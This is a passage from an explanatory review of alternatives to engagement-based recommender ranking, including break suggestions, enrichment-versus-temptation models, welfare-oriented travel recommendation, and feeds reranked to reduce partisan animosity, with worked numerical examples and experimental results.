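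Return visits are still some evidence of value. The economists estimate that about two-thirds of social media use is not due to poor self-control, and people can form habits around things they value, such as a morning news programme. The experiment measured time spent, not which content people came back for, so it can't show how often Agarwal's method would count habit as utility. It does show that a slow effect on visits isn't enough to establish utility.

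People also return for reasons unrelated to the quality of what they last saw, such as having friends on the platform or needing it for work. The base rate in the Hawkes process can account for such visits if they are steady, but not if the platform itself prompts them. For example, Pinterest also applied its new signals to notifications, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.11 per cent. A visit prompted by a notification is weaker evidence of an app's value than an unprompted one.

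Repeat visits can understate a service's value too. For example, a person who finds a job stops visiting the job site. A simulation in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) illustrates how they can overstate it. Simulated people play a game in which they can cooperate or cheat, and they ask a recommender for new partners when their current ones cheat. A recommender that keeps introducing cheats therefore gets more requests than one that introduces cooperative partners. Maximising engagement usually, but not always, led to worse outcomes in this very simple model.

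In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that recommender companies moved from clicks to long-term value but mostly defined that value by "platform-centered behavioral metrics" such as retention. They say that this often fails to reduce harms such as addiction and weaker relationships, and can make them worse. Their paper is a review with no new measurements, but the published tests support their point about how companies define value. Spotify counted listening, Pinterest counted active users and sessions with at least one action, and ShareChat counted next-day use. None of these tests reported whether users thought they were better off.

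A company could check whether repeat visits reflect value by comparing them with what people say. If both reflect value, content that people call worthwhile a week later should also bring them back. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for such a link. Where repeat visits disagree with what people say later, the disagreement may help identify habits that people would prefer to break.

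### Suggesting breaks

A platform that wants users to return may have its own reasons to let them stop. Many apps offer reminders to take a break, but users have to set them up. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) proposes a system that learns when to suggest a break to each person.

One approach models repeat visits with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. Visits depend on the user's interest, as foxes depend on rabbits, and too many visits deplete that interest. Interest recovers when the user takes a break. Without breaks, visits tend to grow until interest is exhausted and then drop sharply. A fall in visits is therefore a late warning, because interest declines first.

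Two quantities determine how many breaks are best. One is α, the rate at which a person's visits would die away without good recommendations. The other is β, the strength with which recommendations draw back someone who is fully interested. The best share of visits on which to suggest a break is

1 − 2α/β, or zero if this is negative

If the pull is four times as strong as the natural decline, the app should suggest a break on half of all visits. The formula for the long-run visit rate then implies the person will open the app a third more often than without breaks. But since half of those visits end in a break, they will see a third less content. If the pull is only 2.5 times as strong, the app should suggest breaks on a fifth of visits, and visits rise by only 4 per cent. If it is at most twice as strong, breaks only reduce visits. Under this model, the best share of visits with a break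 is therefore highest for the people who find the content most compelling.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes were based on a million real film ratings by about 6,000 people. Personalised breaks raised the long-term rate of visits by 5.98 per cent. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit raised it by 5.74 per cent, but only because the researchers chose the best limit after seeing the results. A slightly stricter limit did more harm than good. The experiment does not show that real people's interest runs down and recovers as the equations assume.

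The system also still optimises for engagement, but over a longer period. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that long-term engagement and well-being are closely linked, which seems right for someone who burns out and abandons an app they enjoy. But a person who wants to open the app less often would get breaks timed to make them open it more, and someone whose interest never fades would get no breaks. These may be the people who most want help to stop, and a limit they set themselves, like the ones in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, is a better tool for them.

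## User enrichment: separating lasting value from temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) proposes a recommender that maximises enrichment, the lasting value people get from whatever they end up doing, on the platform or off it. A system that suggests breaks to increase visits, by contrast, does not count the value of what people do while they are away. The paper calls an item's immediate appeal temptation, which affects what people choose whether or not the item is enriching.

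### How users choose

In each round of the model, the platform recommends some items. The user either picks one or takes the outside option, such as studying or gambling online. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

The number c, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. At c = 1 the user always picks what is best for them, and at c = 0 they always pick what is most tempting.

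Suppose c is 0.25. The table shows three videos and two possible outside options, with invented numbers.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Video B | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Video C | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Outside option: gambling | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Outside option: studying | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the user would otherwise be gambling, recommending A achieves nothing, because gambling has a higher choice score. The user still gambles and gets an enrichment of 2. Recommending C keeps the user watching, but gives them an enrichment of only 1. The best recommendation is B, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling and gives them an enrichment of 5. Anwar and colleagues use a similar example, in which a lecture on language models can't compete with gambling, and a cat video can but has little value. The better recommendation is an episode of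 the popular science show *MythBusters*, which holds the user's attention and is worth watching.

If the outside option is studying, the best recommendation is A. The user turns it down and studies, which gives them 9, whereas with B or C they would have kept watching and got 5 or 1. The videos and the user's tastes are the same in both cases, so a platform that used only that information could not tell which video to recommend.

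The right choice also depends on the user's self-control. Someone with c above 0.4 would choose A over gambling and get 8, so the platform should show them A. Temptation can also help users. If the maker of A could raise its temptation from 2 to just over 4 without making it less enriching, even the more impulsive user would choose it over gambling.

### Why the greedy rule is optimal

A platform rarely knows what a particular user would otherwise be doing, but it might know how likely each possibility is. Anwar and colleagues propose recommending the item that would give the user the most enrichment on average across these possibilities. Suppose the outside option is studying with probability p and gambling with probability 1 − p. Recommending A gives an average of 9p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 7p, while B always gives 5. A is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

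This rule is "greedy" because it considers only the current round. Greedy rules often do badly over longer periods, but Anwar and colleagues prove that this one maximises total enrichment over any number of rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which outside option is available. The proof has three main steps:

1. The user always picks the option with the highest choice score, so recommending a list has the same effect as recommending only the item on it with the highest score. The platform therefore has to choose just one item per round.
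2. An item is worth the same in every round until the user consumes it, after which it is no longer available. If the user refuses it, the platform can recommend it again.
3. Now take any plan that starts with an item other than the best one. If the plan would have reached the starting item later anyway, moving it back to its place in the order loses nothing. If it wouldn't have, the platform can replace that item with a better one. Repeating the argument for plans of two rounds, three rounds and so on shows that no plan beats the greedy one.

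The second step leaves out anything that carries over from one round to the next, such as habit, boredom or learning. It would not fit a drama that becomes rewarding only in its fourth episode, or the podcast habits that Spotify's recommender is designed to account for.

### Harm from an extra recommendation

In this model, showing one more item can hurt the user, whereas in most models of recommendation it can't, because the user can ignore it. A user who would otherwise be gambling gets 5 if the platform shows only B, but 1 if it shows B and C. Anwar and colleagues point out that the possible harm has no limit, since an item can be arbitrarily bad for the user and still be tempting enough that the user chooses it.

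This makes it harder for a platform to learn what people like without sacrificing some of their enrichment. The usual method is to show a varied selection and see what users pick, but a larger selection is more likely to include something that draws them away from a better choice.

The idea comes from economics. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who decides in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by lunchtime. This person might go to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the choice. Standard theory can't explain why, because a person who prefers the vegetarian dish could simply order it from a longer menu. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if someone's preferences between menus satisfy four conditions, the value of a menu is

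highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

where u is how good a dish is for the person when nothing tempts them and v is how tempting it is.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 3 − 2 = 1. With both dishes on the menu, the person orders the vegetarian one, but the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because resisting the hamburger reduces its value by 2. If the hamburger's temptation v were 6, the person would give in, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as the hamburger alone.

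In the recommender model, by contrast, a tempting item does harm only if the user picks it. If resisting temptation is unpleasant, a feed full of tempting posts harms even people who scroll past them, and the model understates the harm. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula may understate it too, since the formula counts only the most tempting option. They mention that temptation might add up across options but leave this out to stay close to standard theory.

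In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a person's preferences don't change, so removing an unwanted temptation leaves them better off. In older models, which go back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, the person in the morning and the person at lunchtime have different preferences. Taking the hamburger away pleases one and frustrates the other, so it is never a clear improvement.

Anwar and colleagues describe their objective as a choice of which "self" to serve. They suggest letting new users choose between their system and an engagement-based one, and say that in the two-selves model users would always choose the former. This follows from the theory, but few people use existing controls, which is a reason to doubt that most would make an active choice at all.

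### Evidence from film rentals

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), an early study outside the laboratory, compared what people planned to watch with what they watched. It analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept a queue of films they wanted and could have three at home at a time, with no late fees. They added films to the queue to watch in the future, but chose among the three discs at home when they were ready to watch one.

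Volunteers rated 500 of the films on how much people felt they should watch each one and how much they wanted to. The researchers used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue from details such as a film's genre and age. Documentaries scored high on "should", and science fiction and horror films scored low.

Customers kept "should" films longer. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes returned two films in the opposite order to the one they had planned. This happened 13.3 per cent of the time when the film they had ranked higher was more of a "should" film than the other, and 11.3 per cent of the time when it was less of one.

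"Should" films were slightly less popular than others, and the difference in how long customers kept the two kinds shrank as they gained experience. Both findings count against the explanation that people keep the films they like best, perhaps to watch them again. Milkman and colleagues take the shrinking difference as a sign that people were learning to correct a mistake.

The study supports the idea that immediate appeal matters more when people choose for now than when they choose for later. But the effects are small, and the researchers didn't ask whether customers found the documentaries more worthwhile after watching them. The study also doesn't estimate anything like c, so a platform can't use it to work out how much weight its users put on temptation.

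### Estimating enrichment from choices and ratings

A real platform doesn't know the enrichment or temptation of any item. Anwar and colleagues propose to estimate both from two kinds of data, the choices people make from what they are shown and the ratings they give afterwards. In the model, a rating depends on the same two qualities but with a different weight, f:

feedback score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

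The key assumption is that f is at least as large as c, because people usually think more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose f is 0.75 and the platform knows both weights. Video B has a choice score of 6.5 and a feedback score of 5.5, so

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 6.5

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 5.5

The only solution is an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 7. If people rated items with the same weights they used to choose them, the two equations would be identical and the platform could not separate the two qualities.

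In practice the platform has to estimate the weights too, and most users have rated very few items. The method therefore describes each user and each item with two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation, and uses these to predict the missing values. It adjusts all the numbers together to reduce two kinds of error: gaps between predicted and actual ratings, and cases where the model assigns a higher choice score to an option the user passed over than to the one they picked.

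The method treats as enrichment whatever raises ratings more than it raises choices. This is a normative assumption, and an error in it can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the platform treats ratings as pure enrichment when f is really 0.75. It will then estimate the enrichment of A as 6.5 instead of 8 and that of C as 3.25 instead of 1. If B weren't available, the platform would recommend C to keep the user from gambling. This would leave the user worse off, because gambling is worth 2 and C only 1. Ratings also have the weaknesses of other survey answers.

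### What outside options are worth

A video app can see when a user turns down its recommendations, but it can't see what they do instead, such as studying, and it collects no ratings of those activities. Anwar and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, whose average and spread the platform can estimate from how often people turn down items. Estimating the average enrichment of outside options takes more than these rejection rates, so they suggest brief surveys about what people do off the platform.

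The expected enrichment from recommending an item is then

P × (enrichment of the item) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of outside options)

where P is the probability that the user picks the item.

Suppose the choice scores of outside options average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The user would then pick A 16 per cent of the time, B 84 per cent and C 97 per cent. The table shows the expected enrichment from each recommendation, depending on what the outside options are worth on average.

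| Recommendation | Outside options worth 2 | Worth 4 | Worth 5 | Worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The best recommendation switches from B to A when the average passes about 4.3. Users would behave identically above and below that threshold, so the platform could not tell from their choices, however much data it had, whether the average had passed it. A one-point survey error could lead the platform to retain users it should let leave.

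The formula also assumes that an outside option's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This fits poorly with the rest of the model, where enrichment is part of the choice score, and it can cause mistakes. Suppose the user's outside option is studying half the time and gambling the other half, with an average enrichment of 5.5. Video D has an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 4.2. Its choice score of 4.65 is enough to draw the user away from studying but not from gambling. Recommending D therefore gives an average enrichment of 4, compared with 5.5 if the user sees no recommendation. The formula estimates 5.75 and would rank D above A and B.

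Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and recorded how they reallocated their time. Participants moved to several other kinds of app but also spent substantially more time on activities away from screens, so the alternatives to a platform are much broader than rival apps. The experiment did not measure how worthwhile the reallocated time was.

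Netflix has the same difficulty despite its detailed data on choices. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users, including the choice to watch nothing on a given day. They estimate that replacing the current recommender with a list of popular titles would reduce viewing by 12 per cent, and that returning to the type of system Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4 per cent. But they decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users, because that depends on why recommendations affect choices.

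Another study of Netflix, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), does calculate users' utility, and values the outside option at zero. This common convention in economics is harmless if people leave exactly when leaving is better for them, but risky when temptation affects the decision. A platform that valued studying at zero would recommend B to the student, who would get 5 instead of 9.

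### Tests on simulated users

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users, with 250 items and 100 outside options. The users typically put a weight of about 0.25 on enrichment when choosing and 0.75 when rating. The researchers picked these values to make the effect of temptation easy to see, rather than to estimate how real people behave. After 25 rounds of random recommendations to collect data, each algorithm ran for 50 scored rounds. The score was the total enrichment per user, including enrichment from outside options.

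The new method outperformed four simpler ones in every scenario. The simpler methods ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings, or choice scores inferred from clicks. The result held both when all the inputs except the available outside option were known and when those inputs had to be estimated from data.

The performance of the simpler methods depended heavily on the outside option. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept people away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, ranking by clicks or ratings did harm by keeping people from them. Someone who defends engagement could therefore accept the model and argue that most people would otherwise be doing something less worthwhile, a claim that can't be tested with data from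 inside the platform alone.

The method's success when it knew everything it needed follows almost directly from the proof. The scenarios in which it had to estimate are more informative, and it also did best in a test where a few items had extreme values. But the simulated users followed the model's assumptions about how people choose and rate items. Each algorithm also showed 15 items per round, whereas the proof is about choosing one, and a list of 15 has more room for an item that draws people away from the best choice.

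The other test used data from MovieLens, a film-rating website that has published 32 million of its users' ratings. The data don't show which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers had to simulate this. They took a sample of users and films and treated 25 of each user's ratings as occasions when that user had watched a film. For each occasion, they worked out what a ratings-based recommender would have suggested at the time. If the film the user rated was outside the sample, the researchers counted this as taking the outside option.

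They then assumed that ratings on MovieLens reflect only enrichment, fitted the model to the data, and used it to simulate another 50 rounds. Their method gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

This test can't confirm the model. The choices came partly from a simulation, the ratings counted as enrichment by assumption, and the researchers treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared the algorithms. If real viewers don't choose the way the model describes, the test would not reveal it. The "outside options" were also other films, not sleep or study. The test does show that the method keeps its advantage when tastes resemble those in real ratings, provided the model is right. A more direct test would randomly assign real people different rankings and ask them some days later how worthwhile their time on and off the platform had been.

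Anwar and colleagues think their results suit video platforms better than social feeds. The model seems closer to choosing a film for the evening than to scrolling through a feed, where people see a long series of posts without picking them from a list and rarely rate any.

### Recommending nothing

In the example with the student, the platform recommends A only because the student will ignore it. Recommending nothing would be simpler. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) develops this option for apps that suggest places to go, such as restaurants and museums. Travel takes time and money even if the place is disappointing, so the paper defines utility as the enjoyment of the visit minus the cost of getting there.

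Two proposed rules determine when the app should make a suggestion. Under the probability rule, the app suggests a place only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip. Under the regret rule, it suggests a place only if the user is unlikely to lose much compared with the best alternative. If no place passes, the app makes no suggestion and the user decides alone.

Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city. They trained the recommenders on the first 59 days and compared them on day 60.

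| System | Average utility per trip | Trips not worth their cost | Travellers worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule (at least 60% likely) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender helped 43.8 per cent of travellers but left 39.7 per cent worse off. The regret rule closed about half of the gap in average utility between the standard recommender and one with perfect information about each traveller's tastes. The probability rule was too cautious when it required a 90 per cent chance that a trip would be worth it. The app then never suggested anything, and travellers lost the benefit of its good suggestions.

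Even the recommender with perfect knowledge of tastes left more than a quarter of travellers worse off. Uğurel and Yabe explain that it ignored traffic and what people would have done on their own, so it could send someone to a place they would like when they would otherwise have gone somewhere better. The travellers are again simulated, and the model covers the cost of travel, not temptation, but the results suggest that the outside option matters even when people have no trouble with self-control.

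### Why a platform might not let users go

Recommending B instead of C may not cost a platform much revenue, since the user stays either way, but recommending A to the student means losing the visit and any revenue from it. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2017 news report in which Netflix named sleep as its real competitor. A company that sees sleep as a competitor has little reason to use a ranking that counts going to bed as a good outcome.

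Economic theory gives reasons to expect firms to resist prioritising lasting value. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a monopolist that recommends its own product to people with different tastes, who can judge the product only after trying it. The paper identifies conditions under which the firm makes recommendations that reduce welfare. *Addictive Platforms* (2022) models platforms that can make a service more addictive, which reduces what people gain from joining but makes those who have joined want to spend more time on it.

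*Addictive Platforms* finds that when attention is scarce, competition makes services worse, even though users could move to a platform that treats them better. Each platform becomes more addictive to take time from the others. Limiting how long people can use a platform may make it less addictive and leave them better off, and letting platforms charge for their services can also help.

A platform could adopt part of the objective by maximising only the enrichment people get from its own items. It would then recommend B to both the gambler and the student. The platform wouldn't need to survey anyone about their life outside the app. The gambler would be as well off as under the full objective, but the student would still be watching videos.

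## Societal objectives: ranking for democratic and other public values

A recommender could serve each of its users well and still make life worse for other people. For example, the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from Twitter users' stated preferences had about as many attacks on the reader's political opponents as the engagement feed. The people attacked had no say in the reader's feed, and ranking for long-term returns or enrichment wouldn't help them either, because both objectives count only effects on the user. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* argues that an algorithm that optimises only individual values "has no way to reason about societies".

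Ranking for a societal objective takes these wider effects into account. Most experiments so far have tried to reduce hostility between supporters of opposing political parties.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking score

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took a scale that social scientists already trusted and turned it into instructions for a language model. The scale measures eight anti-democratic attitudes:

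- dislike of the other party's supporters, or "partisan animosity"
- willingness to break democratic rules to help one's own party, or "support for undemocratic practices"
- approval of violence against the other side
- readiness to vote for one's own party's candidates even if they act undemocratically
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have friends in the other party
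- biased judgement of politically charged facts

Political scientists designed the scale for people, so the researchers adapted it for posts. They rated each post from 1 to 3 on how far it would encourage each of the eight attitudes in its readers, then added up the ratings. For partisan animosity, a post starts at 1 and gains a point for partisan name-calling and another for emotional or exaggerated language. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same rules for rating posts. A feed could put the posts with the highest totals at the bottom.

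The scoring rules partly measure tone. For "support for undemocratic practices", a post scores 2 if it contains name-calling or emotional language but doesn't support such a practice, and 3 if it supports one and contains both name-calling and emotional language. So an angry post about potholes that calls the other party idiots scores 2, while a post that calmly proposes ignoring an election result fits none of the rules.

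Study 1 tested the idea with human ratings. In March 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to see one of six versions of a mock feed or no feed. Each feed showed 60 real political posts from Facebook. Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers reversed this scale to measure animosity.

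| Feed | Animosity compared with the engagement feed, in points |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Reading 60 political posts ranked by engagement left people about 8 points more hostile than reading nothing. Moving the worst posts to the bottom avoided about 5 of those points, but so did a chronological feed, which needs no language model. The new ranking could still be useful to a platform, since chronological feeds have reduced use in several companies' own tests. In this study, people spent an average of 489 seconds on the reranked feed and 400 on the engagement feed, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were at least as satisfied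 with the reranked feed as with the engagement feed. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

In Study 2, Jia and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with their own on 200 posts. The totals correlated strongly (0.75). Study 3 repeated the experiment with 558 new participants. Average animosity was 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after a feed reranked with human ratings and 69.3 after one reranked with GPT-4's. Time on the feed again did not differ significantly.

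These studies show that a language model can replace human raters without losing the effect. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because participants read only political posts and answered questions immediately afterwards. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only about 2 per cent of posts on Facebook and 6 per cent on Twitter. The effect also came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

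### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to people's own feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American partisans who had at least some politics in their X feeds. Without help from X, they reordered each participant's "For You" feed as it loaded, using a browser extension that participants installed.

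A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes and flagged it if it expressed at least four. It flagged about one post in ten. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. For one group, it moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent. It showed another group about 11 extra flagged posts a day, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent. Each treatment group had its own control group.

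| Feelings towards the other party, in degrees out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Survey after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Questions inside the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. But the effects in the two experiments were in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts affect people's feelings. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, though the later survey found no lasting change in emotions.

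The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog reports that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. A platform that measured only reactions per post could therefore miss the drop in time spent and likes.

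### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five rankings in a longer experiment. They chose three from a competition they ran for new ranking algorithms and added two of their own. They again used a browser extension, this time on Facebook, Reddit and X, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

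Their main measure of polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with a question about friendship across party lines. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered posts with insults, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042 |
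| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added relevant news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Overall, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

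Polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. If the rankings had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the same statistical test. The finding is more convincing because all five estimates point the same way and because Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect on X. Trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence.

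On average, the new rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms' existing rankings don't always make the best trade-off between business and public goals. The extra time on X doesn't show that people liked the new feeds. Overall, users reported slightly worse experiences of social media, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that both raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

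### How much a small change matters

Critics can fairly say that 1.5 degrees out of 100 is very little. Stray and colleagues compare it with the growth of polarisation in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year, so the rankings undid about two and a half years of growth. Over forty years, that rate adds up to 24 degrees, of which the rankings reversed about 6 per cent.

Some other methods have larger effects at first. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees from interventions such as a single exercise or conversation, but raised doubts about whether such gains last or could reach many people. A platform can run a ranking indefinitely. Six months is also long enough to partly address the concern that effects on X lasted only days, although nobody has shown that people's attitudes stay changed after the ranking stops.

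Earlier experiments with Meta in 2020 found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Those changes didn't target hostile posts directly, which may explain the difference. The results also mean that a societal objective won't work just because it replaces engagement.

An effect on society includes more than these individual effects. Each participant in the Challenge had a new ranking, but nearly everyone they followed still wrote for the old one. If a whole platform changed, users who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists who depend on reach might change how they write. Stray and colleagues expect these changes to increase the benefits. They also point out that the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

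The wider effects could also work against the aim. People who post might learn to express contempt in language that the model doesn't recognise, or the angriest users might move to another platform and become more extreme there. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't measure these effects. A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for entire cities or communities and comparing them with others.

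Warmth between parties does not guarantee a healthier democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether hostility between parties leads to support for undemocratic behaviour or violence. In both Jia's experiments and the Challenge, people's feelings towards the other party changed, but their support for such behaviour did not.

### Rewarding approval across groups

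Bridging-based ranking places posts higher when they appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 80 per cent of a platform's users are on the left and 20 per cent on the right.

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval overall | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| Post B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A ranking by overall approval puts post A first, because the majority loves it. A simple bridging rule ranks posts by the lower of the two groups' approval rates and puts post B first. Under this rule, authors gain little from pleasing their own side even more.

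The platform has to decide which users count as opposing groups. It could ask users about their politics or infer the groups from past disagreements. According to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), X and the online discussion tool Polis have both promoted content supported by users who had previously disagreed, with varying success.

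"Bridging" also describes rankings that raise posts with constructive language, regardless of who approves of them. Uprank Bridging works this way, whereas Diverse Approval uses a language model to estimate whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Neither significantly reduced polarisation by itself, so the evidence for raising such posts without also lowering hostile ones is still weak. Diverse Approval was the only one of the five rankings to significantly reduce time on X.

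A bridging system that rewards approval across one divide can miss hostility across another. If it compares only Democrats and Republicans, and both dislike a small religious minority, a post attacking that minority could score very well. The system would then spread the kind of contempt it was meant to reduce.

### Keeping creators that users will need later

Users also affect one another through the creators they support. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models creators who leave a platform if too few people see their work. If the platform always sends each user to the best creator for them, creators with small audiences may leave, and some of their users may then have no suitable creator.

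Their example has six users and three creators, who can be pictured as readers and columnists. Each columnist needs two readers per period to stay. Readers 1 and 2 get 2 units of value from columnist A, reader 4 gets 2 from B, and reader 6 gets 2 from C. Reader 3 gets 1.1 from A and 0.9 from B, and reader 5 gets 1.1 from B and 0.9 from C.

| | Reader 3 | Reader 5 | Reader 6 | All six readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
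| Best columnist for each reader, first period | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10.2 |
| The same rule after C leaves | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Constrained matching, every period | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 9.8 |

Matching everyone with their favourite gives C only one reader, so C leaves and reader 6 gets nothing from then on. Constrained matching sends reader 5 to C and reader 3 to B. Both readers lose 0.2, but all three columnists stay, and total value is higher from the second period onwards. The platform maximises users' total utility while ensuring that every creator it recommends gets a large enough audience to stay.

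A higher total can still be unfair to someone. In another of the paper's examples, one user loses 8 units so that nine others can gain 1 each. Mladenov and colleagues therefore let the platform subtract a penalty for the largest individual loss, but somebody has to decide its size.

In simulations with some popular and some niche topics, an average of 42 creators stayed on the platform under constrained matching, compared with 34 under the usual rule. Average user welfare also rose. Simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower data gave similar results, although some of the best-served users were worse off. The method assumes that the platform knows how much each user values each creator and how large an audience each creator needs. In practice, it would have to estimate users' utility from behaviour or surveys, which is difficult. Errors could lead the platform to recommend a creator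 whom users don't enjoy in order to keep that creator, who would have stayed anyway.

### Setting the mix of news

A newspaper may want its recommendations to reflect its editorial priorities as well as its readers' clicks. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS that adjusts the mix without retraining the recommender. For articles that belong to one category each, the formula is

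new score = predicted probability of a click × (target share of the category / current share)

Suppose sport makes up 40 per cent of what the system recommends across all readers and politics 20 per cent, while the editors want 20 per cent sport and 30 per cent politics. Sports articles then get a weight of 0.5 and politics articles a weight of 1.5.

| | Sports article | Politics article |
|---|---|---|
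| Casual reader, before | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Casual reader, after | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Sports fan, before | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Sports fan, after | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The casual reader now sees politics first, but the sports fan still sees sport first. The system then rescales each reader's scores to add up to 1. Another setting lets editors blend the new scores with the old ones.

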